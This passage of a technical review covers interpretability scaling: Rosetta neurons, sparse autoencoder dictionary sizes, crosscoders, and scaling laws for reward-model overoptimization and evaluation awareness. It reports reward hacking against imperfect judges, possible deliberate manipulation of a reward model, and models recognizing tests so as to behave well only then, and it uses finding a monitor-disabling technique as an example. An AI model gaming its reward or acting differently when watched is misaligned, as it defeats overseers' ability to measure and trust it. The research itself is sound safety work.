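Dravid and colleagues tested the prediction about selectivity in language models by measuring how strongly each neuron's output raises or lowers the score of every token in the vocabulary. They summarized each neuron's effects by their excess kurtosis, which is zero for a bell curve and high when a few values are far from the rest. A neuron that strongly promotes a handful of related tokens gets a high value.

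The average for Rosetta neurons rose with model size in Pythia, OPT and Qwen2.5. The average for other neurons stayed near zero, as the theory predicts.

For vision models, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated a neuron most, along with maps of where it responded, and asked whether one visual feature explained them all. As the vision models grew, GPT-5.4 labeled more of the Rosetta neurons monosemantic and fewer of the others. These labels are informative but far from perfect, since in a separate check GPT-5.4 predicted which of ten new images would activate a neuron with 79% accuracy, against 50% for guessing.

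Part of the rise in selectivity could come from the matching itself. Rosetta neurons make up a smaller share of the neurons in a larger model. If matching favors selective neurons, a smaller share will tend to be more selective on average, even if no individual neuron has become more selective. Comparing the most selective 1% of neurons at every size, for example, would help rule this out.

Smaller models provide better evidence that these neurons matter to the computation. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) examined five GPT-2 models trained from scratch and found that silencing neurons shared between them significantly increased the loss. The shared neurons appeared early in training and increased steadily, especially in deeper layers, and over 80% were still shared at later checkpoints. Their number therefore grows with training time as well as model size.

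### The shift toward code and mathematics

If larger models isolate less important features, their Rosetta neurons should include more specialized ones. Dravid and colleagues took the 20 passages that activated each Rosetta neuron most and sorted them by type of document. They then compared each type's share of these passages with its share of all the text.

In larger Pythia models, code and mathematics made up more of the passages, while general prose and conversation made up less. All the Pythia models had the same training data, so the larger ones hadn't seen more code. Randomly chosen neurons from outside the Rosetta group didn't show this shift. The pattern was similar in Qwen2.5.

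But rarity alone doesn't explain this. Mathematics made up about 3% of the text and conversation about 4%, yet they moved in opposite directions. Code, at 12%, was more common than either. Conversation may consist mostly of features that also occur in ordinary prose and that small models have already isolated. In that case, a category's frequency poorly predicts when its features will get their own neurons.

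One Rosetta neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model responds to JavaScript. The researchers used its activations to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in six programming languages. The selection scored 0.98, where 1 would mean finding every JavaScript function and nothing else. Random selection scored 0.06, and a non-Rosetta neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored 0.09.

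They then continued training GPT-2 on the selected functions. The functions selected using the Rosetta neuron worked almost as well as the true JavaScript collection, and better than those selected using the other neuron. This shows that a single neuron can be very specific, but the experiment compared only one neuron of each kind.

### Whether separate models learn the same features

The count of Rosetta neurons measures agreement between neurons, which is a stricter standard than agreement between features. Two models can represent the same features but mix them differently across their neurons, and then few neurons will match. So the falling share of Rosetta neurons doesn't by itself show that larger models have less in common.

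Katta (2024) argues in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition* that if models with the same training data and performance learn identical features, superposition can't be a complete account of how they represent those features. Katta starts from Kaplan and colleagues' finding that a transformer's loss depends mainly on its total number of parameters and very little on its shape. Suppose two models have the same number of parameters, but one is deep and the other wide. In the illustrative figures below, the number of parameters is roughly the number of layers times the square of the width.

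| | Deep model | Wide model |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Layers | 40 | 10 |
| Parameters | 40 million | 40 million |
| Total neurons | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Features per neuron, if each model learns 200,000 | 5 | 10 |

If the two models reach the same loss by learning the same features, the wide model has to pack twice as many into each neuron. The number of features that can share a neuron depends on their sparsity, meaning how rarely each one is active. But sparsity is a property of the text, which is the same for both models. Katta concludes that either the models learn different features or superposition is incomplete. Alternatively, compression may take a different form, in which the number of features grows with the square of the number of neurons, or features may be spread across several layers.

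The contradiction depends on assumptions that may not hold. Katta uses a mathematical result that gives the minimum number of neurons needed to recover a set of features, but treats it as the exact number. If the deep model has more neurons than it needs, both models can hold the same features. Katta also divides the features evenly among the layers, although a model might carry the same feature through many layers. Finally, two models with nearly equal loss could differ in many rare features, since each one contributes so little to the average loss.

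Katta's example does expose an assumption in the theory of Rosetta neurons. The theory measures capacity by neuron count, but loss depends mostly on parameter count. With an exponent of 0.6, two wide models should share about a third fewer neurons than two deep ones, even if all four have the same loss. Testing this would show whether neuron count or parameter count better predicts how many shared neurons a new model will have.

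### Models trained to be interpretable

Dravid and colleagues studied models that weren't trained to be interpretable. The company Guide Labs instead chooses a list of human-readable concepts in advance and trains its models to use them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, by Guide Labs researchers Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), reports scaling laws for how well this works. The company has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells this approach and has raised $9.3 million in seed funding to bring interpretable models to market.

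An automated system first labeled more than a trillion tokens of text using over 33,000 concepts. The researchers then added a concept module between the transformer's last layer and the layer that scores possible next tokens. The module rewrites the final activations h as

h = k + u + ε.

Here k is a weighted sum of vectors for the labeled concepts, u is a similar sum for concepts the model learns without labels, and ε is the remainder. Because the output layer is linear, each token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from k, u and ε. If the word "goal" gets a score of 6, for example, 2.5 might come from labeled concepts such as football, 2.7 from unlabeled ones and 0.8 from the remainder.

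The sum is exact for any k and u because ε is defined as the remainder, so what matters is how little ε contributes. During training, the researchers sometimes remove ε at random to discourage the model from relying on it.

Madsen and colleagues trained models across three orders of magnitude of computing power, including both ordinary next-token predictors and diffusion language models, which learn to fill in masked tokens. They followed four measures:

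- Concept loss is the error in detecting which labeled concepts apply to a passage.
- Independence loss measures how much the labeled and discovered parts overlap.
- Concept contribution is the share of the output score that comes from k and u. In the "goal" example, it is 5.2/6, or 0.87.
- Concept alignment is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the tokens a concept promotes match its human label.

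For each measure m, they fitted one formula using only computing power C, and another using parameters P and training tokens D:

m(C) = e ± A·C^−β

m(P, D) = e ± (A_P·P^−α + A_D·D^−β).

As in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for loss, e is the limit at very large scale. The sign depends on whether higher or lower values are better. All four measures improved with computing power. Concept detection and independence depended mostly on the number of parameters, and alignment mostly on the amount of text. The formula with separate terms for parameters and tokens explained 62% to 94% of the variation, while computing power alone explained 49% to 75%.

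The researchers then extrapolated to Steerling-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters trained on 1.35 trillion tokens.

| Measure | Predicted from computing power | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
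| Concept alignment (higher is better) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Three of the four predictions were close, but the match on concept loss is less impressive than it looks because this loss had little room to change. It is an average over more than 33,000 concepts, most of which don't apply to any given passage, so it is always tiny. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026), a summary for a wider audience, gives a fitted value of 0.0023 for a model with 1.2 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens.

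The measured independence loss was lower than the prediction from computing power, but about two and a half times the prediction from the formula with separate terms, which had fitted the small models better. Guide Labs describes the loss as better than predicted, which is true only of the first prediction.

The large model's independence loss stayed low for most of pretraining, then rose sharply in the last third to a peak of about 2.7. Madsen and colleagues saw no such rise in their small-scale experiments. They attribute the large model's rise to two changes in the training schedule, which masked more of the text and gave the model less help from the correct concept labels.

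The loss was 1.91 at the end of pretraining and reached 1.55 only after training on another 150 billion tokens with a revised penalty for overlap. The measured values therefore come from a model trained differently from the small ones. Madsen and colleagues left Steerling-8B out of the fits, but they published the predictions and the results together, so this is a weaker test than a forecast made before training.

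In the forum discussion *Steerling-8B*, one user objected that training on concept labels could make a model look interpretable without the labeled concepts causing its decisions. The module's design partly addresses this objection because the concept vectors contribute directly to the output scores. Adding a concept's vector to the activations also made the concept appear more often in the model's text, although for some less common concepts this had no effect at any strength.

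But the module only breaks down the final activations. It can show that a concept raised a word's score, while the earlier layers that determined that the concept applied remain as hard to understand as in any other transformer. A new circuit for arithmetic or planning could form in those layers without changing any of the four measures much.

### What the counts leave out

Neither set of results measures interpretability directly. Excess kurtosis describes what a neuron promotes in the output, but a neuron that promotes a few related words could still respond to several unrelated kinds of input. The vision tests and the alignment ratings depend on another AI model's judgment, which can change with how broadly categories are defined. A neuron that responds to both violins and trumpets has one meaning if the category is musical instruments, but two if string and brass instruments are separate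 categories. Dravid and colleagues therefore treat their measures as evidence about trends across many neurons, without claiming to define what makes a single neuron monosemantic.

Many features may never get a neuron of their own. GPT-J, for example, represents numbers on a helix spread across many neurons, so a model could become much better at addition without gaining any Rosetta neurons. Finding these features requires other tools, such as sparse autoencoders.

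The scaling law for Rosetta neurons also predicts their number but not what they will represent. As with the quantization model, forecasting a particular feature would require knowing its rank beforehand. Guide Labs avoids this problem for the 33,000 concepts on its list by naming them in advance. Steerling-8B also has about three times as many discovered concepts, which have no names until someone examines them in the trained model.

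## How large a feature dictionary must be to find a given concept

A feature without its own neuron can still have a direction in the model's activations. Sparse autoencoders search for such directions and collect them in a dictionary. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that researchers choose the dictionary's size without knowing how many features the model has. Anyone looking for a particular concept, such as a technique for switching off a monitoring system, therefore needs to know how large the dictionary must be before it is likely to contain that concept.

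### Training a sparse autoencoder

At each layer, a language model represents a token as a vector of activations, x. The encoder of a sparse autoencoder gives every dictionary entry a strength, f_i, and the decoder adds up the entries' directions, d_i, in proportion to those strengths:

f_i = max(0, w_i·x + b_i)

x̂ = b + f_1·d_1 + f_2·d_2 + …

The weights w_i and b_i determine when an entry is active, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts all of these values to minimize

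‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f_1·‖d_1‖ + f_2·‖d_2‖ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty weighted by λ. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could use thousands of entries for every token, and the result would be no easier to read than the original neurons.

The penalty also affects which entries the autoencoder learns. Suppose an activation vector is (3, 4) and every direction has length 1. Two entries pointing along the axes can reconstruct it with strengths 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. One entry pointing along (0.6, 0.8) can reconstruct it with strength 5, for a penalty of 5λ. If this combination is common and the dictionary has room, training will tend to give it its own entry, even if the model represents it as two separate features.

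Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, replaced the penalty with a simpler rule called TopK, which keeps the k strongest entries for each token and sets the rest to zero. They also found ways to prevent most entries from going dead, or ceasing to activate. Without these measures, up to 90% of entries died, compared with only 7% in their largest dictionary, which used them. That dictionary had 16 million entries and was trained on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens.

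### Scaling laws for the dictionary

For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted the reconstruction error L to the number of entries n and the number of active entries k:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26·ln k − 0.017·ln n − 0.042·ln k·ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085·ln k).

An error of 1 is no better than always predicting the average activation, and an error of 0 is perfect. With k = 32, the formula simplifies to about 1.49·n^−0.163 + 0.199. Like a scaling law for language models, this is a power law plus a constant, so the error approaches 0.199 as n grows.

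| Entries in the dictionary | Error with 32 active | Error with 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 0.445 | 0.362 |
| about 1 million | 0.356 | 0.277 |
| about 16 million | 0.299 | 0.231 |
| unlimited | 0.199 | 0.177 |

Halving the part of the error above the floor takes about 70 times as many dictionary entries when 32 are active, and about 23 times as many when 128 are active. The floor implies that even an unlimited dictionary with 32 active entries would leave a fifth of the variation unexplained. Gao and colleagues suggest that the activations may contain unstructured noise or other structure that this method can't capture.

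The exponent therefore depends partly on k, which the researcher chooses, and on the type of autoencoder, since the error fell faster with dictionary size for TopK than for the older design. It also depends on the language model: with k fixed, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their exponents were worse. If the exponent were 0.20 for a small model and 0.15 for a large one, for example, halving the error above the floor would take 32 times as many entries for the small model and about 100 times as many for the large one.

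Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, found a similar pattern when they trained dictionaries of about 32,000 entries on three open Qwen3 models. The dictionaries explained 79.6% of the variation in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but only 74.3% in the 8-billion-parameter model. A team that uses the same dictionary size throughout a model family will probably capture less of each larger model, and may mistake this for a change in the models.

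The part of a model's activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct can matter a lot. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from the 16-million-entry dictionary, GPT-4's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% as much computing power. Yet the same dictionary scored 98.2% on a common measure that compares this increase in loss with the increase from deleting the activations altogether.

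### How often a concept must occur

In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic researchers trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on each token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variation in the layer's activations. Many entries in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens.

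| Entries | Share dead | Entries still alive | One occurrence per this many tokens gives about an even chance of an entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | 12 million |

The last column comes from a test of four kinds of concept: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 examples of each. For each concept, the researchers gave Claude a phrase containing it and noted the five dictionary entries that activated most strongly on the last token. Claude wrote an explanation of each entry, and a person judged whether any explanation specifically picked out the concept.

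Common elements almost always had an entry, while rare ones usually didn't. In all three dictionaries, an element's chance of having an entry passed 50% at a frequency slightly below 1 divided by the number of living entries. Rescaling the frequencies by that number made the three curves nearly coincide. This fits the idea that dictionaries learn concepts roughly in order of frequency, much as language models do under the quantization model.

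The largest dictionary still lacked entries for some concepts that Claude had learned. Claude could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60% of the boroughs. The reconstruction can still preserve a concept that has no entry of its own, because several general entries can identify it together. For example, entries for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would be enough to specify New York City.

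The frequency rule is approximate. Templeton and colleagues counted concepts by searching for single words, so their count for the metal lead included uses of the verb "to lead". A concept might also lack an entry either because it was rare in the dictionary's training data or because Claude had seen it too rarely to represent it clearly. The test can't separate these explanations because the dictionaries and Claude learned from similar mixtures of text.

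### An example of a rare, dangerous concept

Suppose a technique for disabling a particular kind of monitoring system appears once per billion tokens. By the frequency rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live entries to have a 50% chance of including it, roughly 85 times as many as the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has. If 65% of its entries were dead, as in the Sonnet dictionary, it would need nearly 3 billion entries in total.

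A larger dictionary also needs more training text. In the 40 billion tokens that Gao and colleagues used, the technique would appear about 40 times. Templeton and colleagues reason that if every entry needs a fixed number of examples, the training text should grow in proportion to the number of entries. The computation needed to train a dictionary is proportional to entries multiplied by tokens, so increasing both 85-fold would take about 7,000 times as much computation. For a model with 8,000 numbers in each activation vector, a billion entries would require 16 trillion weights in the encoder and decoder.

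It is unclear whether the training text must grow in proportion to the dictionary. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens needed for training to converge on GPT-4 grew only as n^0.65, where n is the number of entries, so ten times the entries took about 4.5 times the tokens. They added that this couldn't continue forever, because each entry would get fewer and fewer examples. Koriagin and colleagues saved a batch of activations and reused it, which separated the number of different activations from the total number of training steps. The smallest batch that came within half a percentage point of the best reconstruction rose from 20 million activations for 16,000 entries to 160 million for 128,000. This growth is linear, at about 1,200 different activations per entry, but the estimate is rough because each batch they tried was twice the size of the one before.

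Good average reconstruction is weak evidence that a dictionary has captured rare concepts. If a concept occurs with probability p on each token, a batch of U independent tokens misses it with probability (1 − p)^U. A batch of 160 million tokens would miss the monitoring technique 85% of the time, and reusing that batch would not add it. With 1.28 billion fresh tokens, the total that Koriagin and colleagues used in their longest runs, the chance of missing it would fall to 28%.

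Researchers who know what they are looking for could train the dictionary on text in which the technique is far more common. That should help if finding the technique depends on how often it appears in the dictionary's training text, but less so if the model itself barely represents it. They could also train a probe on labeled examples. Neither option works for a concept that nobody has thought of, which is where an unsupervised dictionary would be most useful.

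Finding the entry wouldn't show whether the model is dangerous. Templeton and colleagues found entries for deception, power-seeking and security flaws in code, all of which people often write about. They warn that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

### More entries without more concepts

Larger dictionaries often divide concepts that smaller ones already contained, which is called feature splitting. A single entry for San Francisco in the 1-million-entry dictionary for Claude became two entries in the next size and eleven in the largest. The same part of the dictionary also gained a group of entries about earthquakes that had no counterpart in the smallest version. Counting entries does not distinguish new concepts like these from divisions of existing ones.

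Features can keep splitting indefinitely as the dictionary grows. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary with one active entry per token could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by having an entry for each one. Such a dictionary would be a list of examples with no structure.

Specific entries can also distort general ones through feature absorption, in which a general entry stays inactive on some cases because a more specific entry covers them. An entry for words beginning with S might fail to activate on "snake" if "snake" has its own entry. Koriagin and colleagues found that absorption got worse with more varied training data in two of the three dictionary sizes they checked, even as reconstruction improved.

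Chance also affects what a dictionary contains. Paulo and Belrose showed that dictionaries trained with different seeds learn partly different features (cited in He, Shen and colleagues, *Learning to Read Out*, 2026). *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compared several types of dictionary on the Pythia model with 160 million parameters. MP-SAE reconstructed the activations best, explaining 96% of the variation against 90% for TopK. Both scored 0.84 on one measure of consistency between seeds, but on another MP-SAE scored 0.51 and TopK 0.78. An entry that appears in only one of several dictionaries trained on the same model needs independent evidence before anyone treats it as a feature of that model.

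### Curved features that absorb capacity

Some features are curved sets of points, called feature manifolds, that represent one varying property rather than single directions. The circles that represent numbers in GPT-J are an example. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on points on a circle. With more dictionary entries, each entry covered a shorter arc and the training loss fell slightly. The loss stopped falling after dozens of entries for the circle, and after thousands for some higher-dimensional shapes. A dictionary might therefore use many of its entries for common curved features instead of rarer concepts.

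They treat training as a problem of dividing N entries among features. If feature i occurs with probability p_i and causes a loss L_i(n_i) when it has n_i entries, the best division minimizes

p_1·L_1(n_1) + p_2·L_2(n_2) + …

For ordinary one-direction features, one entry each is enough, so N entries find the N most common features. For curved features, they assume that the loss falls as n_i^−β and that frequencies fall with rank as p_i ∝ i^−(1+α). At the best division, moving one entry from one feature to another gains nothing, which makes n_i proportional to p_i^(1/(1+β)). The outcome depends on which exponent is larger. If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller, it grows only as

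N^((1+β)/(1+α)).

For example, when α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary with ten times as many entries finds only five times as many features. A single curved feature can be enough to make a dictionary find far fewer features than it has entries. In a simulation where only the most common feature was curved, a dictionary with 100 million entries found 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real dictionaries behave this way. To estimate α, they measured how quickly activation frequency falls with rank in Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models. The slopes were −0.57 and −0.74, which they interpret as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But the slope in their formula is −(1+α), so these measurements would make α negative, which is impossible under the theory. They also estimated α from the exponents of language-model scaling laws, which gave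 0.07 to 0.34.

The researchers measured a β of about 0.05 on hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, which would be low enough to cause the problem. But real features also vary in intensity, which moves the points toward or away from the center. When they added this variation, the loss stopped improving after about two dictionary entries per dimension, so a circle in a plane would take up only about four. This is the best argument that curved features don't use up much of a dictionary.

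A direct check of Gemma Scope found little sign that many dictionary entries cover the same curve. If they did, their directions would nearly coincide, but only 10 to 100 entries in the dictionaries examined had a neighbor that close. In one dictionary inspected in more detail, those neighbors were dead. Many of the surviving entries in these pairs responded to single digits or letters, so training may have started to divide a curve among several entries and then stopped.

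Even if curvature doesn't absorb dictionary entries, it can make reconstruction worse, because a sum of a few straight directions approximates a curved surface poorly. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to 844 Gemma Scope dictionaries covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. The exponent for dictionary size varied between layers, and the geometry of a layer's activations predicted the exponent better than the layer's depth did. In 150 artificial datasets, the number of dimensions along which the data varied governed how fast reconstruction improved with dictionary size, while curvature governed the error that remained at the largest size.

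Most layers had only two dictionary sizes available, so the exponent at those layers is fitted to two points and doesn't account for a floor. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about applying the GPT-4 formula widely, since Gao and colleagues fitted it at a single layer. The frequency rule from Claude 3 Sonnet also comes from one layer of one model.

### Following features through training

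A dictionary trained on a finished model can't show when its features appeared. Training a separate dictionary on each checkpoint doesn't solve this, because entry 500 in one has no connection to entry 500 in another, and differences between seeds make it hard to match them up. A *crosscoder* avoids the problem by fitting one dictionary to several checkpoints at once. It reads the same token's activations x_1, x_2 and so on from all the checkpoints and computes one shared strength for each entry:

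f_i = max(0, w_i,1·x_1 + w_i,2·x_2 + … + b_i).

It then reconstructs each checkpoint's activations from the shared strengths, using that checkpoint's own set of directions. If an entry's direction has length 0.1 at an early checkpoint and 0.9 at a late one, the feature belongs mostly to the late one.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) used this method to study how three models with about a billion parameters learn grammar. Each dictionary had 16,384 entries and was trained on 400 million tokens. The main test was subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" rather than "is" after a plural subject. Accuracy in Pythia, one of the three models, rose from about 50% (chance) to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. Accuracy in OLMo, another of the models, leveled off after about 33 billion tokens, but its activations kept changing until 3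 trillion.

To find the features that mattered for the task, the researchers estimated how much silencing each feature would change the model's preference for the right word at each checkpoint. They then converted the sizes of these effects into shares that add up to 1. The table gives some examples from Pythia.

| What the entry responds to | Share at 1 billion tokens | Share at 4 billion | Share at 286 billion |
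|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ists" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the models move from features for particular tokens toward more general grammatical ones. The table fits this, but the shares measure relative importance, not whether a feature is present. The "woman" entry hardly mattered at 4 billion tokens, though the model presumably hadn't forgotten the word and may have relied on a more general entry for a while. The shares also don't show whether an entry helped or hurt. With only three checkpoints, chosen because accuracy or activations had changed between them, the experiment can't show whether a feature grew gradually or appeared all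 at once.

Ge and colleagues, in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, also fitted crosscoders to activations from checkpoints, using 800 million tokens. According to He and colleagues, Ge's team made two changes that suit the study of timing. First, a feature counts as active at a checkpoint only if its strength, which is shared across checkpoints, multiplied by the length of its direction at that checkpoint exceeds a learned threshold. This lets a feature appear or fade during training, whereas the shared strength alone would make it active at every checkpoint or at none. Second, they used a sparsity penalty that levels off for large contributions, so it doesn't push strong features toward zero.

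### When the model knows before it can say

"Learning to Read Out" examines a different source of error in estimating when a model gains an ability. The last step in a language model is the readout, a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a row by the final activations gives that token's score. The model must also learn this matrix during training, so it may represent something internally before its readout can express it.

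After 512 updates, or about 1.1 billion tokens, a probe on Pythia-6.9B could tell almost perfectly whether a subject was singular or plural, but the model's own choice between the verb forms was still at chance. He et al. also applied the readouts of other intermediate checkpoints to the same activations, and even the best did no better.

Fitting a crosscoder to the readout's weights at 32 checkpoints shows how the readout develops, and requires no text. In the three Pythia models studied, the readout changed most between about 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training, or roughly 1.1 to 3.4 billion tokens. Induction heads form in about the same period, when most of the improvement in agreement that Bayazit and colleagues used to choose their checkpoints also occurs. Part of a sudden rise in accuracy at this stage could therefore come from the readout. Changes in the readout could also alter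 the measured effects of individual features, because Bayazit and colleagues measured those through each checkpoint's own outputs.

How a feature appears to develop during training can also depend on which checkpoints the researcher includes. In the main crosscoder for Pythia-1B, 24% of the readout's features peaked early and then decayed. When He and colleagues left out the checkpoints before update 256, only 0.02% did.

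He and colleagues tested the cause of the delay by training models with 31 million parameters that differed only in the readout's learning rate. Each fourfold increase in that rate halved the number of updates before a typical readout feature peaked, from 128 to 64 to 32. A faster readout also narrowed the gap between what a probe could find and what the model could express. After 0.27 billion tokens, the fastest model's loss was 2.08 nats lower than the slowest model's, but by the end of training all the losses were within 0.06 nats of each other. Two partly trained models could therefore show a large difference in ability that doesn't predict how they will compare at the end of training. The researchers trained only one model at each setting. The readout also held 42% of the weights in these small models, against about 10% in Pythia-1B, so its learning rate may matter less in larger models.

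## Scaling laws fitted to honesty, evaluation awareness and other safety properties

Counts of neurons and dictionary entries tell researchers how much of a model they can read, but not how it will behave. Several groups have come closer to what Olah proposed by plotting a safety property itself against some measure of scale. The results vary a lot in quality. A few questions help to separate a usable law from a suggestive chart:

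- What is on the horizontal axis? A law for training time or for the number of queries doesn't predict what a larger model will do.
- Does the measured quantity capture the safety property, or only something easier to measure?
- Does that quantity have a maximum or minimum that the curve will eventually run into?
- Is there a formula with published coefficients, or only evidence that the trend goes up or down?
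- How many models support the fit, how many come from the same family, and how many seeds did each size get?
- Did the researchers leave out any models, and would those have changed the result?
- Did anyone use the formula to predict a larger model and then measure it?

### Training against an imperfect judge

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. The reward model makes mistakes, so if training pushes too hard, the language model learns to write answers that the reward model overrates. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this problem grows.

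Human judgments were too expensive for so many measurements, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of these labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked the gold model's scores for the answers.

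One way to optimize is best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the small reward model scores highest. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", and the gold model gave it 0.48. The best of 100 was a description of a tornado. The small model's score had risen from 0.23 to 0.90, but the gold score had fallen to −0.34. Single questions are erratic (by 30,000 samples, the gold score for this one was back up to 0.55), but the averages over many questions follow simple formulas:

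R(d) = d·(α − β·d) for best-of-n sampling

R(d) = d·(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning

R is the average gold score, measured relative to the starting model's score. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimized model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a divergence of 5.9 nats and a distance of 2.4.

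The coefficient α sets how much real improvement each step away from the starting model brings at first. This improvement is smaller than the rise in the small reward model's scores, because the selection partly favors answers whose scores are raised by random errors. The coefficient β sets how quickly the gains turn into losses. Gao and colleagues attribute it mostly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data, where its scores are least reliable.

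For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β, where it reaches α²/4β. (A caption in the paper gives α/2β as the peak score, but that is the distance.) With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, sampling about 1,400 answers gives the peak score of 1.25. Beyond d = 5, the gold score is lower than it was at the start.

In reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), so it is very sensitive to β. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 nats to about 20. A modest error in an extrapolated β could lead a developer to stop training far too late.

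β fell smoothly as the small reward models grew, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of their size, and α hardly changed in reinforcement learning. That makes it possible to estimate the peak for a reward model of a size nobody has trained. But Gao and colleagues didn't hold back a larger reward model to check such an estimate. Their advance prediction was about distance instead: they chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, then ran the experiment with up to 60,000, and the formula held.

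The law also didn't fit two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters, which did little better than chance, so the researchers left them out. They warn that a more capable language model might deliberately manipulate its reward model, which could break the pattern. They tried only two sizes of language model, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, and the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both.

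The reinforcement-learning formula also applies to methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), it described how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence.

### Whether a model can tell that it is being tested

A model that recognizes a safety test could behave well only during the test. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that this ability follows a power law in model size across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters.

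They used 203 example prompts to build a probe for each layer from the difference between the average activations for test and deployment contexts. They then applied the probes to 400 other prompts, some from tests and some typical of ordinary use, and kept the best-scoring layer for each model. The score was the AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen prompt of one kind above a randomly chosen prompt of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The power law was fitted to the AUROC's distance from 0.5, which can't exceed 0.5.

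A rising power law has no maximum, so a score with a maximum can follow one only over a limited range of model sizes. Suppose the probe's readings for each kind of prompt follow a bell curve, and the gap between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, doubles with every tenfold increase in model size. The gap can keep growing indefinitely, but the AUROC levels off as it approaches its maximum of 1.

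| Relative model size | Gap between averages | AUROC | Distance from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 1.43 | 0.84 | 0.34 |
| 1,000 | 2.87 | 0.98 | 0.48 |

Over the first three rows, the AUROC's distance from 0.5 nearly doubles each time, and a power law fits it well. Extended to the fourth row, that power law predicts a distance of about 0.64, which is impossible because the AUROC cannot exceed 1. The 15 models span a factor of about 260 in size, similar to the range covered by the first three rows. Fitting the amount by which the AUROC falls short of 1 would be safer.

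The evidence for any one curve is thin. Chaudhary and colleagues give no exponent or measure of fit, and they didn't predict the results of a larger model. The four families they list contain only ten models, five of them from Google's Gemma 3, so the count of 15 may include the Qwen 2.5 models that they excluded from the main analysis. They excluded Qwen because its results looked anomalous and because other work had suggested that Qwen models had seen some benchmarks in training. But Qwen's scores also didn't rise with size, and a law can't be said to hold across families if it leaves one out for this reason.

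Choosing the best layer could also produce part of the trend. With 400 prompts, chance alone typically moves an AUROC by about 0.03, and because the measure is distance from 0.5, a shift in either direction counts as awareness. The best of many layers will therefore look better than a typical one even if none contains anything useful, and larger models usually have more layers to choose from.

*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) repeated the measurement with more model sizes per family and found no scaling law common to the families.

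| Family | Parameters, in billions | Best AUROC at each size |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5, 1.5, 3, 7, 14, 32 | 0.71, 0.79, 0.79, 0.69, 0.75, 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 | 2, 9, 27 | 0.76, 0.66, 0.59 |
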